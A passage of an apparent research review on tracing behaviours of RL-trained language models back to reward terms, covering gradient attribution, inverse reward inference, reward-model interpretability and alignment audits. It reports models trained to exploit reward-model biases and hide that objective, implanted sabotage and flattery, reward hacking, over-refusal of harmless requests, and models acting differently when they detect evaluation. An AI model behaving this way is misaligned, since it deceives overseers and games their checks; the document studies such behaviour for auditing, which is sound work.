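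In all three seeds, the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone had a positive cosine similarity with a target built from real occurrences of the word (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 1 is a perfect match). A target that placed the word at the start of the reply gave similarities near zero or below. Attribution may therefore work better for the few words that express a behaviour than for whole responses. This is tentative, because the test compared gradients for a single unusual word, while flattery can be spread over a whole answer. Nautiyal also deliberately chose a concentrated cause, and cites research in which sycophancy was so widespread in the preference data that filtering it out meant discarding much of the data.

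### From a rollout back to a term

Even a perfect method for finding the responsible rollouts would not show which reward term was responsible. In BehaviorTrace, the term was known in advance, and a record of the bonus would have identified the rollouts without any gradients. In a run with several terms, a rollout's gradient is its advantage multiplied by ∇log π(y|x), which is the same whichever term the reward came from. The terms differ only in how much they contributed to the advantage, and those contributions have to come from the score records.

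An investigator who looks at a single rollout can also blame the wrong term. In the earlier table of four recorded rollouts, rollout 2 was flattering and had the highest advantage, 1.34, so an influence method would probably identify it as a source of flattery. Correctness supplied 1.12 of that advantage and approval only 0.22, which makes correctness appear responsible. But correctness also contributed −1.12 to the advantage of rollout 3, which was flattering too. Suppose that reinforcing a flattering rollout raises flattery by one unit per point of advantage and reinforcing a blunt one lowers it by the same amount. Over the whole group, correctness then contributes −1.12 + 1.12 − 1.12 + 1.12 = 0 to flattery, and approval contributes 0.67 + 0.22 + 0.67 + 0.22 = 1.78. The investigator therefore has to add up each term's contributions over all the rollouts, including those that don't show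 the behaviour.

When a behaviour appears on the prompts that the term scored, this calculation adds little to the simpler comparison of scores within a group. It could be more useful when the behaviour appears on prompts that the term never scored. In the goblin case, investigators with the training records could compute ∇F for goblins on ordinary prompts and test whether the updates from Nerdy rollouts pointed in that direction. A positive result would support OpenAI's explanation that the habit transferred, provided other rollouts with equally large gradients didn't match ∇F just as well.

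## Inferring the reward from the model's outputs

An outside auditor usually has no score records or gradients, can't retrain the model with one of the reward's terms removed, and may be unable to compute the probability of a response. But anyone who can sample text from the model before and after reinforcement learning can compare the two sets of samples and estimate the implicit reward by inverse reinforcement learning.

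### From pairs of outputs to a reward

The auditor usually gives the trained model and the reference model the same prompts, pairs their responses, and fits a reward function that scores the trained model's response above the reference model's. To check the fitted reward, the auditor then trains a new copy of the reference model on it and compares the result with the original trained model.

To see what the fit estimates, take two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, one from each model. The probability that the trained model wrote y and the reference model wrote y′ is π(y|x) × π_ref(y′|x). For the opposite case it is π(y′|x) × π_ref(y|x). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that y is the trained model's response:

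odds = [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] / [π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)]

Many methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the difference between the two rewards. With enough samples and a flexible enough reward function, the fitted reward difference therefore equals the difference between the two log-ratios. In the three-response example, the odds for B against A are (0.538/0.300)/(0.330/0.500) = 2.72. The logarithm of 2.72 is 1, and B earned one more point than A.

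The estimate has the same ambiguities as the exact log-ratio, including how the reward splits into terms, and sampling adds further difficulties. If training doubled the rate of goblin metaphors from 0.03% to 0.06%, 50,000 responses from each model would contain about 15 before training and 30 after. An auditor who already suspected goblins could notice the increase, but one who compared thousands of rare words would find many that differed as much by chance. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual identifiability results also fail if a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. The auditor's samples would then come from a policy that ordinary users never encounter.

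### An early attempt

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this method on two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained both models with PPO to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could compare the recovered reward with the real one. To recover the reward, they froze a model's internal representation of text and trained one linear layer on top to score non-toxic text above toxic text.

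Their method requires a margin between the two scores instead of modelling the odds. In the three-response example, the standard margin loss would place B exactly one margin above A and C, whether the true gap was 0.1 or 5. A reward fitted this way can rank responses, but its gaps do not estimate the size of the original gaps.

The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward did. This is odd because a faithful reconstruction would repeat the original's mistakes. The likely reason is that the fit seems to have used sentences that people had already labelled for toxicity, instead of unfiltered outputs from the two models. If so, the accuracy shows that the models represent toxicity, but it is weak evidence about which reward trained them.

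Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table shows the share of toxic outputs on a set of test prompts.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The match is informative for the smaller model but less so for the larger one. The original training had hardly reduced the larger model's toxicity, so a recovered reward with almost no effect would have matched nearly as well.

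The fit also produced many different rewards. Among the 60 versions from successive passes over the data, Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that classified about equally well. Some gave toxic text strongly negative scores, while others gave non-toxic text strongly positive ones. A reward of 0 for non-toxic text and −5 for toxic text differs only by a constant from a reward of 5 and 0, so both lead to the same policy. The variety is also no evidence about what any person preferred, because the versions are stages of a single fit to the same data. Joselowitz and colleagues nonetheless regard it as a strength because it may reflect a range of human preferences.

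### A distribution over reward weights

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over the rewards that fit, instead of choosing one. The reward of a response is θ·φ(y), a weighted sum of features. Here φ(y) is the list of numbers with which a language model represents the text, and θ contains one weight for each number. The prior, which expresses the auditor's beliefs before seeing any data, gives every weight a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the probability of each observed pair:

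P(y is the trained model's response) = 1/(1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(y) − φ(y′))))

where α is a fixed scale. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these probabilities into a posterior distribution for the weights. The posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

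Each weight in the fitted reward applies to one of the language model's internal features, not to a reward term such as approval. Because φ depends only on the response, the fitted reward cannot capture a criterion that also depends on the prompt, such as whether an answer agrees with the user's mistake.

The main test again used models trained with PPO against a toxicity classifier. The original and trained models each continued every prompt for about 20 tokens. The fitted reward identified the trained model's continuation in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are hard to judge on their own because two models often give similar responses. In the three-response example, even the true reward would identify the right response only 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

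Bou and colleagues also used the inferred reward to score single texts. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one, was 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. On a second task, where the original reward scored helpfulness, the AUROC was 0.70 for both models.

In the retraining check, a model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. Pairwise accuracy did not reflect this improvement, as it was 76% with one round and 75% with five. A reward can evidently score existing responses accurately and still fail when a new model optimises it, because training moves the model towards responses that neither of the original two models would have written.

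In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict between tests when they gave extra weight to pairs that the fitted reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. With one fitting method, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.760 to 0.802, but it also raised the distance from the true reward, after adjusting for shifts and scale, from 0.709 to 0.822. The paper's text describes this version as the most faithful, but its table of results shows the opposite.

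### What more data cannot settle

Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. In their approximation, this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, which they interpret as a dramatic reduction in non-identifiability. However, Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the fall of 701 is only 0.34 per weight, or a typical reduction of 29% in each weight's variance.

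More importantly, the log-determinant mixes sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the auditor collects more pairs, with uncertainty that more pairs of the same kind can't reduce. The second kind arises when the weights can change without changing any pair's probability. As *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) explains, the data determine only the region of values that fit, and the prior determines the distribution within that region.

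The earlier regression with three candidate terms gives an example. The responses A, B and C fit any weights of the form 1 − d for correctness, 1 − d for approval and d for worked explanations. Suppose the auditor gives each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Unlimited data rule out all other combinations, but among those that remain, the posterior density of d is proportional to

exp(−[(1 − d)² + (1 − d)² + d²]/2)

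The posterior for the weight on explanations is a normal distribution with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.58. The auditor's best estimate is therefore 0.33 for correctness, 0.33 for approval and 0.67 for explanations, even if the true weights are 1, 1 and 0. This happens because the prior gives small weights higher probability, and a single weight on explanations can replace a weight on each of the other two terms.

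The exact posterior for d keeps its standard deviation of 0.58 however many samples of A, B and C the auditor collects. An approximation with a separate normal distribution for each weight can't represent weights that trade off against one another. With more samples, it keeps narrowing around 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67 and its log-determinant keeps falling, even though the data never separate the terms. The fall that Bou and colleagues report could therefore mean either that the data identified the weights or that the approximation became too narrow around values that depend on the prior.

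The posterior can still help an auditor recognise unfamiliar inputs. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance of the reward identified the responses to those prompts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier's scores stayed below 0.6.

### Splitting the fitted reward into features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to separate the total reward into its parts. They give a reward network five responses to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the reference model, and train it to pick out the trained model's response. As with pairs, the fitted score estimates the log-ratio up to a constant for each prompt.

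They tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B trained against five known reward models. In the table, the rank correlation compares the fitted reward with the original one, and the overlap is between the top tenth of responses under each reward. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared a model retrained on the fitted reward with the original trained model, so 50% means GPT-4 preferred them equally often.

| Original reward | Rank correlation | Overlap in top tenth | Win rate after retraining |
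|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum correlation, but only Ultra-RM reaches it in these results. All three measures were lowest for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, but one case can't establish that composite rewards are harder to recover. Beigi and colleagues could have used ArmoRM's separate scores to test directly whether the recovered parts match the real ones, but they compared only the totals.

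The reference model earned 2.15 points from the original reward, the retrained model 4.41 and the original trained model 4.55, so retraining recovered 94% of the gain. But the retrained model's KL divergence from the original trained model was still 0.024, about half of the reference model's 0.046. (The paper's appendix prints some of its divergences ten times larger, so these values are uncertain.) Direct Preference Optimization, applied to outputs of the same two models without a separate reward network, did slightly better on both measures, with 4.52 points and a divergence of 0.018. Reproducing the trained model's behaviour therefore doesn't require an explicit account of the reward or its individual terms.

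To split the fitted reward, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They apply it to the last layer of activations in their own reward network. The final score is a weighted sum of these activations, so it also becomes a weighted sum of the features:

R(x, y) ≈ ω₁f₁(x, y) + ω₂f₂(x, y) + … + constant

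Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and ωᵢ is the number of points it adds per unit of activation.

Finding the features behind an unwanted behaviour takes about 100 to 500 labelled examples of that behaviour. A feature counts as problematic if it adds reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For models that wrote overlong answers, 22 features met both conditions, and Beigi and colleagues grouped them into verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For models that refused harmless requests, 19 features did, including stock refusals and hedging.

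The combined contribution of the problematic features distinguished bad responses from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of reward hacking. The reward the models had exploited reached only 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules, such as one based on length, reached 0.58 to 0.79. The paper also states a precision above 90%, but its tables don't report precision at any threshold. The method needs labels, which is a serious limitation for attribution because an auditor can't label a behaviour nobody has noticed.

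The groups of features probably deserve more trust than the individual features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one case, autoencoders trained on activations from Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The type that Beigi and colleagues use, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features, depended more on the seed than an older type did. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the useful signal, and that the unstable ones still lie in reproducible regions of the activation space. An autoencoder trained with a new seed might therefore find a different number of features for restatement, but still find some.

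### Changed behaviour and designed terms

The recovered features describe how the model's responses changed, and they may not match the terms the designers wrote. The reward network learns only from the two models' outputs, so composite rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same features, apart from random variation.

The features can point to a criterion that no term rewarded. In an earlier example, training on correctness alone raised the share of long responses from 50% to 64%, because correct responses were more often long. A reward network that could measure length but not judge correctness would give long responses 0.57 points more than short ones. A network that could judge both would correctly give length no weight. This is a realistic risk for IR³, whose reward network has about 98 million parameters and may be unable to check a difficult proof or program.

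Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can lead to the same policy, but argue that their method doesn't need the original reward, only one that faithfully explains the change in behaviour and supports reliable interventions on its features. This is reasonable when the aim is to repair a finished model, because developers can train it further on the reconstructed reward, with the problematic features removed or penalised, and then measure whether the behaviour has gone. When they penalised the features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This repair did not require knowing which part of the original reward had encouraged the unnecessary refusals.

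Even for repair, the explanation has to separate the unwanted behaviour from useful behaviour that accompanies it. In the length example, suppose the developers train the model again with a penalty of 0.57 points for long responses, using β = 1 and the trained model as the new reference policy. The share of long responses returns to 50%, but the share of correct responses falls from 73% to 66%. The repair may also fail on prompts unlike those the auditor sampled. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two rewards can produce identical outputs in training and still encourage very different behaviour when conditions change.

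The reply doesn't cover developers who want to correct the original reward before training another model. They might see a flattery feature and remove the approval term when the flattery came from a reward for worked explanations, and the next model would flatter just as much. To choose the right term, they could regress the fitted reward on the actual terms' scores or, if the terms are collinear, retrain without the suspected term.

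## Examining the internals of the reward model and the trained model

Developers who have their models' weights can look inside the models for further evidence. If a reward term is itself a network trained to predict preferences, its internals may show what the term rewards. The trained model's internals may show which criterion it acts on, and so answer the question of internal attribution. Connecting what the term rewards to the criterion the model acts on takes a further step.

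### Splitting a reward model's score

Language models and most reward models process text in layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. Every block adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream. A reward model reads the final stream h at the last token and converts it into a score:

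r = w·h + b

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of everything the blocks have added, the score is also a sum, with one contribution w·(block output) per block, plus the contribution of the input text's initial encoding and b. This split is called linear attribution. It is exact, but it counts only what each block adds directly. Suppose an early block detects praise and adds 0.2 points itself, and a late block adds 2 points whenever the early one has detected praise. Linear attribution gives the late block ten times as much credit, although disabling the early block would cost 2.2 points and disabling the late one only 2.

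Patching measures a block's full effect on the reward model's score. The investigator runs the model on one response, replaces the block's activations with those recorded on another response, runs the rest of the network, and observes how the score changes.

In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared the two methods on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and on ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives. Both models have 32 layers and therefore 64 blocks. Nadaf ran linear attribution on about 695 pairs of responses per model and found that, for helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs. Nadaf then patched every block for one pair per category and calculated the rank correlation between the size of a block's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

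| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If linear attribution identified the blocks that matter most, these correlations would be close to 1. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, linear attribution gave the last MLP the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points.

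Nadaf explains that late blocks are redundant because parallel paths compensate for them. This can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, since no block comes after it to compensate. Perhaps the last MLP adds nearly the same amount to both responses, so exchanging its output changes little. The methods would then disagree because linear attribution measures the size of a contribution, while patching measures how much of the difference between two responses depends on it. The test covers only six pairs, probably because patching one pair takes about 30 minutes, compared with 10 seconds for linear attribution. The result is a good reason not to treat the split as causal, but six pairs are too few to show how often the two methods disagree.

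Some interventions also provide less evidence than they seem to. Nadaf extracted directions in the residual stream that represent concepts such as agreement and verbosity, and added multiples of them to the stream. Skywork's score rose linearly, most steeply for agreement, at about 1.0 point per unit. But for all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with w. This pattern would follow from simple arithmetic if the direction was added just before the final score, so the linear increase may add no evidence beyond the alignment itself. When Nadaf scored actual responses, both reward models preferred the less sycophantic one, although this test had only two pairs. Finding that a direction labelled "agreement" raises the score therefore doesn't establish that a reward model rewards sycophancy.

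### Features behind inflated scores

A block does many things at once, so several groups have used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller units, called features. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, and the score becomes a weighted sum of features, as in the reward that Beigi and colleagues inferred. The same caution about linear attribution applies here. A more direct test is to suppress a feature and score the response again.

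In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour Markdown formatting, such as bold text and bulleted lists. They had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one in plain text. They then set to zero the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and tested how well six reward models chose the better of two answers.

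| Test set | Average accuracy before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (correct answer has better formatting) | 88.1% | −5.1 points |
| Normal (same formatting) | 74.2% | −1.0 point |
| Hard (wrong answer has better formatting) | 46.2% | +7.3 points |

The improvement on the hard set shows that the features influenced the scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that suppressing them eliminates the differences due to formatting, but the gap between the easy and hard sets shrank only from 42 points to about 30. The remaining gap must come from formatting features other than these ten or from other aspects of style.

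The same features can also matter to different degrees in different reward models. When Sun and colleagues suppressed ten features selected on Skywork in a reward model from the Tülu 3 project, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard set and fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy one. Finding a feature in a reward model therefore doesn't establish how much it contributes to the reward.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, looked for features that led a reward model to give undeservedly high scores to individual steps in mathematical reasoning. In one example, the model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. They labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly, and selected features whose activations differed between these steps and the others. They then rescored each step with the features set to a range of typical values and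 averaged the results. Scores for the undeserving steps fell by about 0.04, while changing random features had almost no effect. The random features are a valuable control because any edit to a network's activations might lower its scores. But a fall of 0.04 leaves most of a score like 0.973 unexplained.

Both methods need examples of the bias in advance. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* and similar work may identify more biases, but even a complete list would describe only what the reward term favours. Finding out whether the policy learned to exploit a bias requires examining the policy itself.

 

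*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suggests monitoring a reward model's unstable features while the policy trains, so that developers can intervene before the policy exploits them.

### Comparing the model before and after training

To find out what training changed in the policy, an investigator can give the reference model and the trained model the same texts and compare their activations. If each model were given its own outputs instead, a feature could be more active in the trained model simply because that model writes about different things.

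A crosscoder makes the comparison easier to interpret. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once with a single set of features, so the investigator can see which features the models share and which belong mainly to one of them. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) applies a crosscoder to a base Qwen model and two versions of it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the strength of shared features. An investigator who looks only for new features may therefore miss what a reward did. Several reward terms are also more likely to have acted on the same feature, since they would all have been adjusting an existing set.

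*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that the usual training objectives for crosscoders are not sensitive enough to subtle shifts from fine-tuning, and proposes one designed for them. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the models' next-token predictions, and notes that the choice of texts affects which biases appear.

A feature that changed may have nothing to do with the behaviour, so the investigator also has to intervene on it. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. If the behaviour becomes more common, the feature can produce it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, report that adding a "refusal" direction to a small Llama model induced refusals 94% of the time. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) uses steering to study tool use that a model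 learned through reinforcement learning. Suppressing the feature tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

Neither intervention involves the reward. If suppressing a praise feature makes a model stop flattering, the investigator has found part of the mechanism for flattery, but the feature might have been just as strong before training.

### The hidden-objectives audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) is the best-known test of whether people can work out what a model has learned to pursue. The researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams to investigate it.

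In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to act on these biases and hide its objective.

Three of the four teams detected the objective. One way to detect it was to examine the model with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents. The model's output also sometimes contained information about the biases when it wasn't writing as the assistant. This happened in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant.

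Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeatable version in which AI agents investigate the same model through conversation, analysis of its training data and interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

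The replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues is especially useful for attribution because its training resembled training on a composite reward with one term per bias. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on pairs of responses, using Direct Preference Optimization instead of reinforcement learning. Each response's score depended on how many of 46 biases it exploited where they applied. They left five other biases out of this stage, but the model came to exploit those more often too. As with the goblins, score attribution attributes the additional behaviour to none of the terms, although the training caused it.

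Sheshadri and colleagues then looked for features that were highly active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of the top 20 also fired when the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and it fired on the documents about the biases. They conclude that the model had learned a common mechanism for these behaviours. If so, dozens of terms had strengthened a single feature, and finding it would not show which term was responsible for a particular film recommendation.

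The evidence suggests a common mechanism but is incomplete. In the original Llama model, the feature fired mainly on scientific and technical text. This could explain why it responds to decimals and population figures, but less easily why it responds to appeals to vote. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report suppressing the feature to see whether the model stopped exploiting the biases.

### Later audits

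Results from 2026 suggest that access to a model's internals often helps less than it did in that audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

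| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a second model | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering towards honesty made the results worse, because the steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. This is a general risk with steering, since it can produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

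In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write programs that contained the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder's features clearly related to competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. When the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes on one model from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two tools without access to the model's internals reached 15 in 16. The results may differ from those of the earlier audit partly because *AuditBench* used a publicly available autoencoder, whereas the successful interpretability work in the earlier audit used one trained on the documents that had instilled the objective.

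Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, relied on behaviour alone. A human auditor, working with an automated agent that produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, correctly classified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. The agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it.

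All these audits used behaviours that researchers had implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's benefit on such models may not carry over to behaviours that arose naturally. Implanted behaviours are also easier to confirm, because someone knows the right answer. To succeed, an auditor only had to identify the behaviour or objective, not say which part of the training produced it.

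### From training examples to features

Habibi and colleagues address that question for supervised fine-tuning. Their method first approximates a behaviour as a weighted sum of features and then estimates how each training example changes the weights. They studied refusals in Llama-3.2-3B, using 75 features whose activations differed between harmful and harmless prompts. The weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

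X contains the features' activations on each test prompt, Y contains the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", and λ penalises large weights. For each of 200 training examples, they took one gradient step, measured how X and Y changed, and calculated the resulting change in W.

One example paired a refusal with a request for a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it shifted the weight of a feature for violent scenes towards refusal. It did the same to a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and it shifted one for copyright permissions towards compliance. If a single example affects several features, a reward term that scores thousands of rollouts will probably affect many more.

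The weights describe the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, they predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. In the model fitted to harmful prompts, the largest weight in favour of refusal belonged to a feature that was more active when the model refused less. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the regression, which used the feature to offset others. This is a version of the problem with collinear reward terms, where a regression can fit well and still assign the wrong weights.

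They also retrained the model without examples that human reviewers, guided by the method, had judged misdirected. Accuracy on 200 prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, a difference of nine prompts. They did not compare this with removing the same number of examples at random, and each version had only one run.

These examples had target responses and no rewards, so the results don't cover reward terms. But the calculation needs only a gradient step, so in a reinforcement-learning run, developers could replace the supervised example with the part of the update that comes from one reward term. Repeating this for every term would produce a table of each term's effect on each feature. The table would have the same limitations as other ways of splitting updates, including that it couldn't show how training would have gone without a given term.

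### From a feature to a reward term

If suppressing a praise feature in the trained model sharply reduces flattery, that is good evidence for attributing the flattery to that feature. But the approval term and a politeness term could both have strengthened the feature, and either could have strengthened others too. The trained model contains only their combined effect, so this evidence doesn't show how much each term contributed.

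One way to connect the feature to a term is to compare checkpoints from runs with and without it. The investigator should use the same autoencoder for both, because autoencoders trained separately find different features even in the same model. The feature's activation shows whether the term strengthened it, and suppressing the feature in both models shows how much of the term's effect depends on it. The following figures are invented:

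| Model | Flattery normally | Flattery with the feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with approval | 67% | 45% |
| Trained without approval | 43% | 41% |
| Difference | 24 points | 4 points |

Here, about 20 of the 24 points that approval added depend on the praise feature. Without the second model, the investigator would see only the fall from 67% to 45% and couldn't tell whether it was related to approval.

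Comparing runs without identifying features is less informative. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the main direction in which training had changed a model's weights. In a normal run, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, while in a run with reward hacking it was roughly 0.2 lower. This comparison may help developers notice that a run has gone wrong, but it doesn't link the direction to a criterion.

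When a second run is too expensive, the investigator can generate responses to the same prompts with the feature on and off and score both sets on every term. Again with invented figures:

| Term | Weight | Score with feature on | Score with feature off | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Approval | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | +0.30 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

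Approval and politeness both reward what the feature does, and correctness slightly penalises it. If approval is a learned reward model, the investigator can also suppress its features for praise and check whether the difference of 0.30 disappears. If it does, that would link a feature of the reward model to a feature of the policy through the score.

Saved rollouts allow a similar test without steering. The earlier covariance formula holds for any number attached to a response, so g can be the average activation of the praise feature when a fixed model reads the response. The covariance of g with a term's score within each prompt, divided by β, gives the rate at which the feature's activation on the optimal policy's text would rise as the term's weight increased. This describes the text but doesn't establish that the policy uses the feature when writing it.

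Comparing each term's scores with the feature on and off shows which terms would reward the feature now. It doesn't show which term strengthened the feature during training, when the rollouts were different and another term may have dominated the updates. Steering may also make the text less fluent, which would lower several scores regardless of what the feature represents, so the investigator should repeat the test with random features.

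The test also needs prompts on which the term applies. In the goblin case, investigators could look for a feature that drives the creature metaphors under the Nerdy prompt and check whether the Nerdy reward scores responses higher when that feature is active. They could then suppress the feature on ordinary prompts. If the goblins disappeared there too, the habit would share a mechanism across both kinds of prompt, as OpenAI's explanation of transfer suggests. To show that the Nerdy reward had strengthened that mechanism, they would still need a checkpoint from a run without that reward.
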